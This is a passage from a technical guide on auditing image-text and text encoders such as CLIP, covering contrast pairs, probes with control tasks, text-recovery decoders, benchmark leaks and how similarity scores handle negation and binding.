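The unrelated request, such as "water the plants by the window", should change the embedding a lot, which shows how far apart two embeddings from this encoder normally are. In CompoSET, the two pictures in a pair have an average cosine similarity of 0.986 in CLIP's image encoder, and pictures of unrelated scenes have 0.609. For unit-length embeddings, the corresponding distances are 0.17 and 0.88, so the embeddings of a pair are about a fifth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes.

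The third control is a *lexical baseline*, the score of a probe that receives only the words in a request, without their order. A probe is a small model trained to recover a fact, usually from an embedding. On pairs that change a word, the baseline can reach 100%, so recovering "left" from the embedding 95% of the time shows only that the embedding kept the word. On pairs that reorder words, the baseline is 50%, and a probe on the embedding that reliably scores higher must be using information about order.

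Even when two prompts differ only in the order of their nouns, a probe may be telling them apart by which one is more plausible. Garg and Shani point out that people usually write "cup on table" and hardly ever "table on cup". Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of text encoders by pairing nouns at random, which gave prompts like "a crab lifting a rhino", where neither order is the usual one.

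### How a program can pass without looking

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the modern form of the method. Its test set has 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One caption might describe a tree in a shopping cart, and the other a shopping cart in a tree. An item counts toward a model's text score if the model picks the right caption for both pictures, toward its image score if it picks the right picture for both captions, and toward its group score if it does both. None of the twelve models tested did much better than chance.

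Some of these failures had little to do with word order. Diwan and colleagues reviewed all 400 items and found only 171 that tested composition alone. In others, the object that distinguished the pictures was tiny or blurred, or a caption fitted both pictures. One item required a model to read the French words for hot and cold.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered 400 items too few to draw conclusions about particular relations, and built ARO, a set of more than 50,000 cases. They took annotated photographs and swapped the objects or attributes in the description. In each case, a program must choose the right caption for one picture, so the swapped caption is always wrong. It is often also absurd, and a program can reject a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph.

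*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave captions without the pictures to two models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. These models beat the best CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks from ARO and two similar test sets.

Negation was especially easy to exploit in the older tests because people made the wrong captions by adding "no" or "not", so the negated caption was always wrong. Fine-tuning CLIP on such captions raised its score on this kind of test to 99.5%, compared with 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The same training made almost no difference on Hsieh and colleagues' own test of replaced words. A model that has learned to reject every caption containing "not" would handle a request like "do not touch the knife" poorly.

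A leak of this kind casts doubt on high scores more than on low ones. Most of the models Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested scored near or below chance on relations even though the wrong answers were guessable, so guessability cannot explain those failures.

Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent wrong captions and then removed cases until their two blind models scored 50%. But a captioning model that Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained for *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* still scored 82.4% on SugarCrepe without the pictures, while CLIP scored 72.9% with them. In many of the cases where the wrong caption had an extra detail, sentence length alone was enough to identify it.

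Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong answers from the same source, offering more than one wrong answer, and matching several pictures to several captions at once. Matching helps because, if each of two captions is right for one picture and wrong for the other, a program that ignores the pictures must choose the same caption both times. It gets exactly one right, so it scores zero if credit requires both.

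The What'sUp set from Kamath, Hessel and Chang allows this kind of scoring. They used a tripod to take 205 sets of four photographs of household objects, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. The captions in each set differ only in the preposition. A model that always guesses that the mug is on the table gets a quarter of the points when each picture is scored separately, but none when it must get both "on" and "under" right. Delisle and Perona report that one CLIP model chose correctly for 92.2% of the "on" pictures and only 22.3% of the "under" pictures, which looks much more like a tendency to choose "on" than an understanding of the word.

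### When success is an accident

Image generators and robots produce behaviour instead of choosing an answer, so they can pass a test by luck in other ways. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) describes two for negated prompts. Asked for "a cup that is not flying", a generator that ignores "not" will probably succeed anyway, because cups rarely fly. Asked for "a non-wooden bench", it can succeed by leaving out the bench. The paper therefore forbids only things that could plausibly appear, and requires every named object to be in the picture.

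The same rules apply to robots. A robot that never moves obeys "do not touch the knife", so the test should count a success only if the robot also moves the cup. The knife should lie where the arm will hit it unless the robot avoids it.

Elfatairy and colleagues note that their test lacks a useful control, a prompt that doesn't mention the tested attribute at all. Adding this control to the knife example gives three requests: touch the knife, do not touch the knife, and a request that doesn't mention the knife. Suppose the robot hits the knife in 5% of trials when nobody mentions it and in 5% when told not to touch it. Its 95% success rate at avoiding the knife is then no evidence that the prohibition had any effect. If it instead hits the knife in 30% of trials when told not to touch it, the word "knife" is probably making the arm move towards the knife.

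The starting scene can also reveal the answer, so both requests in a pair should start from the same scene, with every object that either request needs. The last binding pair in the table needs a red cup, a blue cup, a red plate and a blue plate. For left and right, the cup should start in a neutral position, because a robot that does nothing would pass if the cup were already on the correct side.

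### What researchers use now

CompoSET, published in October 2026, applies most of these lessons. It has 1,776 items built from 80 realistic generated scenes, with about 22 edits per scene. Each edit changes one thing in the picture and the matching phrase in the caption. On average, 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in sets like Winoground, where the two pictures usually show different scenes. One of the two authors checked every item by hand and threw out 22.4% of the attempted edits, so anyone generating pairs automatically should expect to discard many of them.

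*Auto-Comp* (2026) automates more of the work. It makes one set of wrong captions by swapping attributes between objects, and a larger set by also combining the attributes and objects in other ways. For two objects, the first set has 1 wrong caption and the larger set has 15. It also produces a minimal and a contextual version of each concept, so a researcher can measure the effect of the added context.

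An auditor can borrow pairs from these sets but will still have to write some. CompoSET covers counts, positions and swapped attributes, but none of its 16 types of edit tests "not". Still images also can't test much about the order of events.

Researchers also disagree about scoring. Write $S_{jk}$ for the similarity of picture *j* and caption *k*. The group score that Winoground introduced requires both correct similarities, $S_{11}$ and $S_{22}$, to beat both wrong ones, which happens one time in six if the four numbers are in random order. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, consider this too strict and ask only for the better overall matching:

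$$S_{11}+S_{22}>S_{12}+S_{21}$$

A random guess is then right half the time. Under this rule, GPT-4.1's score on Winoground rises from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the human estimate of 85.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people saw one picture and one caption at a time and couldn't use the fact that each caption belonged to exactly one picture. A robot can't use it either, because it gets one request at a time.

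Let $S_{11}=0.30$, $S_{22}=0.28$, $S_{12}=0.27$ and $S_{21}=0.29$. The matching is correct because the correct pairs total 0.58 and the swapped pairs total 0.56. The group score fails because picture 2 scores higher with caption 1 than with its own. Winoground's image score passes because, for each caption, the right picture scores higher than the wrong one. Picture search and similarity rewards also hold the text fixed and compare pictures, so the image score is the relevant one for them.

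The example also shows that a general preference for one caption can push the group score below one in six. All 22 encoders scored below that level on CompoSET, and the best scored 13.9%. Delisle and Perona conclude from the very low scores on colour swaps that encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but those scores could also come from caption preferences unrelated to colour.

### How many pairs are enough

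If a system succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 trials and a result near 50%, this is about 7 percentage points. A robot that scores 55% may be guessing.

| Trials | Margin near 50% | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 10 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | 7 points | 1.5% |
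| 400 | 5 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.3% |

The last column gives the 95% upper limit and matters most for prohibitions. A robot that avoids the knife in all 200 trials may still hit it as often as once in about 67 trials.

The number of trials needed depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of telling a system from a guesser, about 29 trials are enough if the system's true success rate is 75%. At 60% it takes about 194, and at 55% about 780. Each distinction needs this many trials of its own, and 200 trials spread over five distinctions leave only 40 for each. Delisle and Perona prefer at least 50 items per type of edit before reporting a result, which is enough to reveal a large failure but not a modest one.

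The formula also assumes independent trials, but trials in the same scene are not independent. When Delisle and Perona allowed for shared scenes, their intervals became 27% to 71% wider. A similar correction would turn the 7 points into 9 to 12, as if the auditor had run only about 70 to 125 independent trials. Adding new scenes and wordings therefore helps more than repeating old ones.

Running a pair of texts through an encoder takes very little time, so an auditor can test several hundred pairs for every distinction on the list. Each robot trial takes minutes and needs someone to reset the table, so it makes sense to use most of the trials for the distinctions at the top of the harm ranking.

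## Testing whether the encoder keeps the difference

Once the contrast pairs are written, the auditor can run them through the encoder alone, before involving a robot or an image generator, to check whether "left" or "not" can still be recovered from the embeddings. The simplest test measures the distance between the two embeddings in a pair. A stronger test trains a probe to recover one fact from them, and the strongest trains a large model to reconstruct the whole sentence.

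### Distance between the two embeddings

If the two embeddings are identical at the precision the system uses, they are an exact collision and the pair needs no further testing. If they differ, the distance between them has to be compared with the distances for the paraphrase and the unrelated request. Even a small distance doesn't prove that the encoder lost the difference.

Garg and Shani measured such distances in the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models. The average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.992 when they changed a spatial relation in a caption and 0.943 when they changed a colour.

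Some of the movement for relation edits may be unrelated to meaning. Before the first layer mixes information from other words into the end marker's state, the cosine was 1.000 for colour edits but already 0.996 for relation edits. The likely reason is that replacing "on top of" with "under" shortens the prompt. This moves the end marker two places earlier, and its starting vector depends on its position.

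A large distance proves only that the encoder gives the requests different vectors. In SigLIP, another image-text encoder, editing the relation moved the vector about twice as far as in CLIP, measured as one minus the cosine, but a probe recovered the new relation no more often. The change is useful only if it goes in a direction that means "right" whatever the objects are, and distance doesn't measure direction.

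### A linear probe

A linear probe multiplies the embedding *u* by a learned matrix *A*, adds learned constants *b*, and turns the result into a probability for each possible answer *y*, such as "left" or "right":

$$P(y\mid u)=\mathrm{softmax}(Au+b)_y$$

The encoder stays frozen, and training changes only *A* and *b*. The auditor trains the probe on some requests and tests it on others, preferably about different objects.

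If the probe succeeds on new requests and beats the lexical baseline, the encoder's output contains the distinction, because the probe can recover it. A policy whose first layer is a learned matrix could compute the same function as the probe, but it may not do so. A fixed formula such as cosine similarity may be unable to compute it.

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) show clearly that CLIP's text vector keeps track of which colour belongs to which object. They gave CLIP descriptions such as "blue cylinder and red cube" and trained one linear probe per object to name that object's colour from the text vector. The probes chose from eight colours and were tested on combinations of colour and object that were absent from training. They were right essentially 100% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing.

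For comparison, they trained an encoder from scratch to identify which colours a text mentioned, without linking them to objects. Probes on that encoder still scored 85%. A probe with access to only the two colours would be right about half the time, so the encoder must have kept some binding that its training did not reward. 85% is therefore a stricter baseline than 12%, and CLIP's vector still scores higher.

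### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can memorise answers instead of finding them in the embedding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cup" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. The labels have no connection with grammar or meaning, so a probe can score well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is the difference between two accuracies:

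$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an encoder from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good when judged on the real task alone. The control task shows that the large network could have reached nearly the same score by memorising words. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

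In an audit of "left" and "right", the control could randomly label each pair of objects "left" or "right" and use that label for every sentence about the pair. It also helps to test the probe on objects it wasn't trained on, because it has no memorised answers for them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but some researchers doubt its assumption that random labels keep the answer out of the embedding. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, while the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. An embedding that identifies each word supports any labelling of words, including a random one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*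 (2020) offers an alternative that scores how compactly one can describe the labels given the embeddings and needs less tuning of the probe.

### Why a failed probe proves less

A successful probe shows that the encoder keeps the difference, because the probe is a function that recovers it from the encoder's output. Failure is less conclusive, since it may depend on the kind of probe, its training examples or its settings. The encoder may keep the difference in a form that no linear probe can use, or the probe may have had too few examples.

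A probe's settings can also make it miss a difference. Most probes penalise large weights to discourage memorising, but if two embeddings are very close, the probe needs large weights to tell them apart, and the penalty prevents that. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) ran into this problem in *Discarded or Unreachable?* while studying left and right in ten image-text encoders. One of their measurements came out at exactly 50% because the relevant part of the vectors was only about 0.05 long and the penalty had pushed the weights to zero. When they rescaled the vectors and chose the penalty from the training data, the result changed for every encoder.

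Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also checked whether their probes could detect a signal planted on purpose. They first pasted two objects onto a plain background, swapped their places, and trained several probes to recover from the pooled image vector which object was on the left. On nine of the ten encoders, no probe reached 60%. They then planted an artificial label in the same vectors, as strong as the change caused by the swap. The non-linear probes recovered the label at least 97.8% of the time, even in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Those probes could therefore find a signal of that size, so the earlier failure is unlikely to come from a shortage of data. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude only that none of their probes recovers from those vectors which object was on the left.

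The same check works for text. The auditor adds a small fixed vector to a random half of the embeddings and confirms that the probe can detect it. The vector has the same length as the measured gap between "left" and "right".

### A decoder that rewrites the sentence

A probe tests one fact at a time, and someone has to think of that fact first. A decoder receives only the vector and has to reconstruct the whole original sentence. Kamath and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind on image-text encoders in 2023. They fine-tuned the language model T5-large on about three million web captions, each paired with its vector from a frozen encoder. They tested it on CompPrompts, a set of 18,100 prompts ranging from "a cat" to "an orange cat to the left of a dog". The method needs no pictures, so the prompts can describe scenes that nobody has photographed.

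A recovered sentence counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly. More lenient measures hide the errors that matter here. On one standard similarity measure, "four of the shrimps and a rabbit" scored 0.91 out of 1 against the original, "two rabbits and three shrimps".

The decoder recovered an average of 13.2% of the prompts from CLIP ViT-B/32, 28.5% from the larger ViT-L/14, and 41.6% from SBERT, a sentence encoder trained only on text. Kamath and colleagues also trained an encoder specifically to produce vectors that a decoder could turn back into text, and its recovery rate was 92.9%. A single vector can therefore hold enough information to reconstruct most of these prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because this encoder's vectors had 1,024 numbers and CLIP ViT-B/32's have 512.

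Later research supports the point that a single vector has room for the exact wording of a short text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2text, a decoder that drafts a text, then repeatedly embeds the draft, compares the result with the target vector and corrects the draft. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports that the original vec2text study recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), researchers adjusted a single input vector until an unchanged language model reproduced a chosen text word for word.

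The averages for CompPrompts leave out counting and negation, on which the encoders mostly did worse. The table below gives exact recovery (%) for prompt types that match the five distinctions. RoBERTa-CLIP is a CLIP model whose text encoder started as a language model.

| Type of prompt | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | RoBERTa-CLIP | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two cats | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 37.3 |
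| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| a cat that is not yawning | 6.8 | 7.8 | 58.4 | 19.4 |
| a cat on the left | 34.6 | 53.2 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 44.8 |
| a cat before yawning | 17.0 | 58.6 | 28.4 | 57.6 |
| a cat before chasing a dog | 3.4 | 21.6 | 26.8 | 4.8 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 32.8 |

No encoder here kept two counts at once. Negation improved most when the text encoder was first trained as a language model, probably because captions so rarely contain "not". Relations between two objects were much harder to recover than the position of one. The rows about position include words such as "above" and "behind" as well as "left" and "right". For "left" and "right" alone, recovery between two objects was only 0.6% from ViT-B/32 and 4.4% from ViT-L/14.

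These figures exaggerate the loss, because exact recovery can fail for reasons unrelated to the distinction. From ViT-B/32, the decoder recovered plain prompts like "a cat" only 3.0% of the time, since it tended to add details. It turned "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", for example, which counts as a failure even though the tarantula is still there. The cases where the decoder got all the words right are a better test of whether it could match each attribute to the correct object. In those cases, it put the words in the wrong order 51.8% of the time for ViT-B/32 and 55.5% for ViT-L/14.

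The decoder's failure seems to contradict Koishigarina and colleagues, whose probes recovered binding from CLIP's text vector almost perfectly. Training probably explains the difference. The probes were trained only to recover binding, using simple sentences with few objects. The decoder was trained on web captions, where word order seldom matters, and had to handle a much wider range of sentences. T5 may also write "a dog chasing a cat" because that is the more usual sentence. The probe results show that the information is present, at least in simple sentences, but the decoder's failure suggests that a general decoder with ordinary training data may not learn to extract it.

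When a decoder recovers unusual sentences exactly, the vector must contain everything in them, including distinctions the auditor never thought to test. When it fails, the auditor can ask it an easier question. For a contrast pair *a* and *b*, the decoder gives each sentence a probability for a given vector *v*, and the auditor computes

$$D(v)=\log P(a\mid v)-\log P(b\mid v)$$

The encoder has kept the difference if $D(E(a))$ is reliably greater than $D(E(b))$. A bias toward the more usual sentence raises both values by about the same amount, so it largely cancels out. Extra words like "in a hand" no longer matter either, because the decoder only compares two given sentences.

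### From recovering the text to matching pictures

Kamath and colleagues then checked whether text recovery predicts how well the whole model matches captions to pictures. They built ControlledImCaps, a set of 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". They used Winoground's image score, which counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the right photograph for each caption.

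| Distinction | Text recovery, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right of another object | 4.4% | 4% |
| Before or after | 26.8% | 7% |
| Action of one object | 71.6% | 84% |
| Adjective | 81.8% | 65% |

Kamath and colleagues also ran the decoder on these captions and judged its output by hand, so that trivial slips didn't count as errors. ViT-L/14 failed the image test 96% of the time when the decoder got either caption wrong, and still failed 59% of the time when it got both right. They conclude that text recovery is necessary for correct matching but not sufficient.

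The evidence that recovery is not sufficient is very strong. RoBERTa-CLIP's vectors allowed 92.3% recovery for prompts like "a cat on the left", but its image score on such captions was 1%. The evidence that recovery is necessary is weaker. The same model had only 17% recovery for adjectives, presumably because the decoder added details, but its image score was 80%. The 96% figure is better evidence, but it is still a correlation, and the image encoder may have failed independently on left and right. A failed recovery test is therefore a reason to expect problems. If the test succeeds, the auditor still has to test the scoring rule, which can miss a negation that the embedding contains.

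### Spatial relations in one sentence and in five

Garg and Shani (October 2026) studied spatial relations in more detail. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people labelled the objects and the relations between them. Software turned the labels into captions of up to five short sentences, then changed one colour or one relation. The test set, CASP-VL, has 2,400 colour edits and 1,491 relation edits.

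A linear probe learns from the unedited captions to name the colour or relation, and the researchers then test it on edited captions. If the probe has merely learned that lights are usually outside shops, it will still answer "outside" when the caption changes to "A light is inside a shop". Their score, called EICS, is how often the probe gives the new answer, minus the rate expected from guessing:

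$$\text{EICS}=\Pr\big[f(h(\tilde x))=\tilde y\big]-\frac{1}{|C|}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the edited caption, *h* is the encoder's vector for it, *f* is the probe, $\tilde y$ is the new answer, and |*C*| is the number of possible answers, which is 12 for colours and 16 for relations. The best possible score is 0.917 for colours and 0.938 for relations.

| What the probe receives | Colour | Relation |
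|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, state at the end marker | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, average of all token states | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, the edited word's own tokens | 0.917 | 0.930 |

For relations, a score of 0.070 means that the probe named the new relation about 13% of the time, compared with 43% for a probe given only a list of the words. For colours, CLIP's vector was nearly as good as the list. The token states at the relation word identified the relation almost perfectly, so the loss happens when the encoder condenses the caption into one vector. But as Garg and Shani note, this near-perfect score shows only that a word's state identifies the word, not that it contains which object is on which side.

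Wider text encoders did not help. On one split of the data, ViT-B/32, which has 512 numbers per state, scored 0.066 for relations, while two CLIP models with 768 scored 0.053 and 0.045. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues had found that moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised recovery by 20.7 points on prompts without spatial relations but by only 4 points on prompts with them.

The test makes the loss look larger than it would be for a short command. Five sentences contain several relation words, and nothing marks which one the label refers to. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, CLIP's score for relations rose from 0.066 to 0.487, while word counts reached the maximum of 0.938. The probe then named the relation correctly about 55% of the time, so the loss was serious but far from total. Merging near-synonyms such as "above" and "over" also raised CLIP's score on the full captions,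 to 0.227, against 0.375 for word counts.

The penalty on large weights may also have contributed. Garg and Shani scaled every vector to length 1 and used one fixed penalty, although relation edits moved the vectors by only about 0.13. A neural-network probe with a weaker penalty scored 0.086, which suggests that the penalty is not the main cause. But that probe also did worse than the linear one on word counts, so it is not a strong check. Planting an artificial signal of the same size would be a better test.

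CASP-VL provides little evidence about left and right. Only 91 of its 1,491 relation edits swap "left of" and "right of". In one split of the data, only ten test captions had "right of" as the new relation, and the probe got all ten wrong. The CompPrompts results for these two words are better evidence, despite the problems with exact recovery.

Garg and Shani tested word order separately, using 1,280 single sentences and versions with the two objects swapped, such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A probe distinguished the originals from the swapped versions 57.4% of the time, against a lexical baseline of 50%. They interpret the result as a weak trace of word order, and as an upper limit, because the probe may partly be detecting which sentence is more plausible.

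The low score is hard to interpret, however, because "original" and "swapped" differ only in which order is more usual. If both orders were equally usual, a probe could not learn to tell the two labels apart, even from an encoder that kept word order perfectly. An auditor should instead test whether the probe can tell which of the two named objects is on top, or on the left, as Koishigarina and colleagues did for colours.

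### Pooling can lose left and right in pictures too

Audits of picture search and similarity rewards have to include the image encoder. The encoder usually computes a vector for each small patch of the picture and then pools these into one vector, which can remove information about how objects are arranged. In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's pictures with pasted objects, probes failed on the pooled vectors, but a fixed formula applied to the patch vectors gave the correct arrangement (left, right, above or below) between 81% and 99% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 25% for guessing.

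By contrast, a linear probe recovered left or right from the pooled vector between 65% and 94% of the time on the What'sUp photographs. In these, a small object moves around a chair or table that stays in the centre, so the small object's position alone gives the answer. Pictures in which two objects swap places are harder because the vector must also encode which object is where. An auditor who tests only photographs like those in What'sUp could pass an encoder that fails when objects swap places.

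In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language*, An, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern by a different method. They cut pictures into tiles and shuffled them, then measured how much each tile's features depended on its position in the picture. Features in the middle layers depended noticeably on position, but the final embedding hardly did.

### Testing the numbers the reader receives

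The same encoder can therefore pass or fail depending on which of its outputs the auditor tests. In CLIP, a relation that can be recovered almost perfectly from its own token states is much harder to recover from the pooled vector. This matters a lot for picture search and similarity rewards, and less for an image generator that receives every token state.

The safest approach is to record the numbers as they enter the reader while the complete system is running. They will then reflect any standard text the software puts around the request, any words it cuts off, and any rounding. Published scores may come from a different point. Garg and Shani, for instance, took CLIP's states before the final rescaling and matrix multiplication, but picture search compares the vector produced after those steps. Their result is a good reason to test that vector, though it still has to be tested directly.

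If the reader receives a state for each token, a probe for single words will nearly always pass, because each state identifies its own word. The useful test pairs are then those that differ only in word order, and the probe needs access to all the states at once. Some robots have a small learned network between the encoder and the policy, in which case the auditor should probe both the network's input and its output. If the probe can recover "left" from the input but not from the output, replacing the encoder is unlikely to solve the problem.

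## Testing whether a similarity score respects negation and binding

A probe may recover "no" from a query's embedding while an image search engine still returns the wrong images. An auditor can find this readout fault only by testing the ranking itself. Similarly, when a similarity score is used as a reward, the auditor has to test the score itself.

### Whether "no" changes the ranking

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on CLIP ViT-B/32 with photographs from COCO, in which people have labelled the objects. For many objects X, they ranked the photographs once for "a X" and once for "no X".

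CLIP detects the objects well. For "a X", a photograph with the object outscored one without it 88% of the time. But "no X" ranked the photographs in almost the same order as "a X", with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Trivial rewordings of a query gave a correlation of 0.95, and unrelated queries gave 0.27.

If CLIP handled "no" correctly, it would score photographs without X above photographs with X for the query "no X", but it did so only 11.2% of the time. That is almost exactly what we would expect if the word had no effect, since a ranking that puts photographs with X first 88% of the time puts them second the other 12%. An auditor can test for this by adding the success rates for "a knife" and "no knife". If they total about 100%, the "no" is not affecting the ranking.

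Queries about two objects also went wrong. For "neither A nor B", the photographs with neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair. For "A and B", the photographs with both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of pairs.

Fine-tuning did not fix the ranking. Alshehri and colleagues tested plain CLIP and five versions that other researchers had fine-tuned, most of them specifically on negation. The table below compares each model's ranking result with its score on FACTOR-Bench, the paper's own test, where a model gets one picture and chooses between two captions. Guessing gives 50% in both columns.

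| Model | Ranks pictures correctly for "no X" | Chooses the right caption, negation items |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% | 58.0% |
| NegCLIP | 9.3% | 66.0% |
| CoN-CLIP | 17.2% | 67.7% |
| CLIP-NegFull | 12.7% | 73.7% |
| NegCLIP-NegFull | 10.9% | 77.3% |
| NegationCLIP | 19.0% | 76.3% |

The columns differ so much because they compare different pairs of scores. Suppose a picture with a knife scores 0.30 for "a knife" and 0.27 for "no knife", while a picture without one scores 0.20 for "a knife" and 0.22 for "no knife". The correct caption scores higher for both pictures. But someone who searches for "no knife" gets the picture with the knife first, because 0.27 is more than 0.22. A published score for choosing captions is therefore a poor guide to picture search.

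### What NegBench measures

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, the best-known test of negation for these models. It has two main tasks and about 79,000 examples, built from photographs, videos and chest X-rays.

In the multiple-choice task, a model picks one of four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny. Most CLIP-type models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. Increasing model size from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was affirmative and 3% when it was a negation.

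A result of 3% is far worse than guessing because of how the task is designed. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct answer is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers is "This image does not include a dog". A similarity score that ignores "not" rates the wrong answer higher because there is a dog in the photograph.

The retrieval task adds a negation, such as "There is no x in the image", to an ordinary caption, and the model must find the original photograph. CLIP ranked the right photograph in its top five 54.8% of the time with the ordinary captions and 48.0% with the negated ones. This small drop is weak evidence that CLIP handles negation, because a model can often find the photograph from the rest of the caption alone.

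Another problem, which Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, is that NegBench counts only one photograph as correct for each caption, although many others may fit "a clean kitchen with no person in sight". They instead have a vision-language model judge whether each result shows the requested scene and whether it contains the forbidden object. The first check matters because a model being tested could avoid the forbidden object by returning irrelevant pictures. CoN-CLIP did this for some queries, and Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives negated captions nearly the same embedding whatever they negate.

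### Where the negation goes

To find out why "no" has so little effect, Alshehri and colleagues split the query's embedding *t* into two parts. The concept part is the closest match to *t* that one can build from the embeddings of the plain concepts, such as "a knife". The remainder is whatever is left, and it is at right angles to those embeddings. For a picture with embedding *v*, the score splits in the same way:

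$$v\cdot t = v\cdot t_{\text{concept}} + v\cdot t_{\text{rest}}$$

The concept part can only add up the evidence for each concept using fixed weights. In CLIP, the weights for two concepts were nearly equal, so this part acts much like an average, whether the query uses "and", "or" or "neither". Any correction for "neither" has to come from the remainder.

Two measurements describe what the remainder does. *Operator gain* is the remainder's share of the variation in scores across pictures:

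$$G=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v\cdot t_{\text{rest}})}{\mathrm{Var}(v\cdot t_{\text{concept}})+\mathrm{Var}(v\cdot t_{\text{rest}})}$$

*Operator alignment* is how often a picture that satisfies the query outscores one that violates it when both are scored by the remainder alone. At 50% the remainder is no better than chance, and below 50% it usually favors the picture that violates the query.

An invented example shows how the two interact. For "no knife", the concept part contributes 0.25 to the score of a picture with a knife and 0.18 to the score of one without. The remainder contributes −0.01 and +0.01, respectively. The remainder is aligned correctly, but its gain is only about 0.08, so the picture with the knife still scores higher, at 0.24 against 0.19. Multiplying the remainder by five changes the scores to 0.20 and 0.23, so the picture without a knife scores higher.

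This multiplication is the paper's amplification test. For "no X", alignment was 68%, and amplifying the remainder raised the success rate from 12% to 66%. The embedding therefore holds some usable information about the negation, but too weakly for the ordinary score to reflect it. For "neither A nor B", alignment was 17%, and amplification did not help because the remainder itself gave higher scores to pictures that contain the objects.

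This test lets an auditor tell a weak signal from a reversed one. It also shows how good the ranking could get by amplifying the signal alone, and 66% is too low for most uses.

### Scoring each concept separately

Since CLIP detects single objects well, Alshehri and colleagues use it only for that and apply the logic in ordinary code. A language model first splits the query "umbrella and no person" into two concepts and marks "person" as absent. CLIP then scores the picture against each concept, and a formula turns each similarity *s* into a number between 0 and 1:

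$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-30(s-0.22)}}$$

For a concept that should be absent, the code replaces *p* with $1-p$. For "and", it takes the harmonic mean of the numbers, which stays low if either number is low. For "or", it uses an average that stays close to the larger number.

| Photograph | Umbrella | Person | Plain average | Separate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and person | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
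| Umbrella only | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

With these made-up values, a plain average puts the wrong photograph first and separate scoring puts the right one first.

Separate scoring got 88.7% on the "no X" ranking test, which is a good result for search. Replacing *p* with $1-p$ reverses the ranking for "X", so the figure measures how well CLIP detects objects and isn't evidence that CLIP represents negation.

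The complete method adds the result to the ordinary similarity score as a correction, so the rest of the query, such as the scene or style, still counts. On FACTOR-Bench, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for the best fine-tuned model. Accuracy was 90.4% on items where CLIP detected every concept reliably and 76.0% where it detected at least one poorly. The correction barely changed ordinary search.

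Alshehri and colleagues claim success only for logical words applied to one or two visual concepts, although a small extra test with three concepts also went well (80.5%, against 51.0% for plain CLIP). They leave binding, relations and counting open. Binding is an obstacle because code can combine a score for "red cup" with one for "blue plate", but if CLIP also gives "red cup" a high score when the cup is blue and the plate is red, the combined score is unreliable.

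### When each encoder keeps the binding but the comparison loses it

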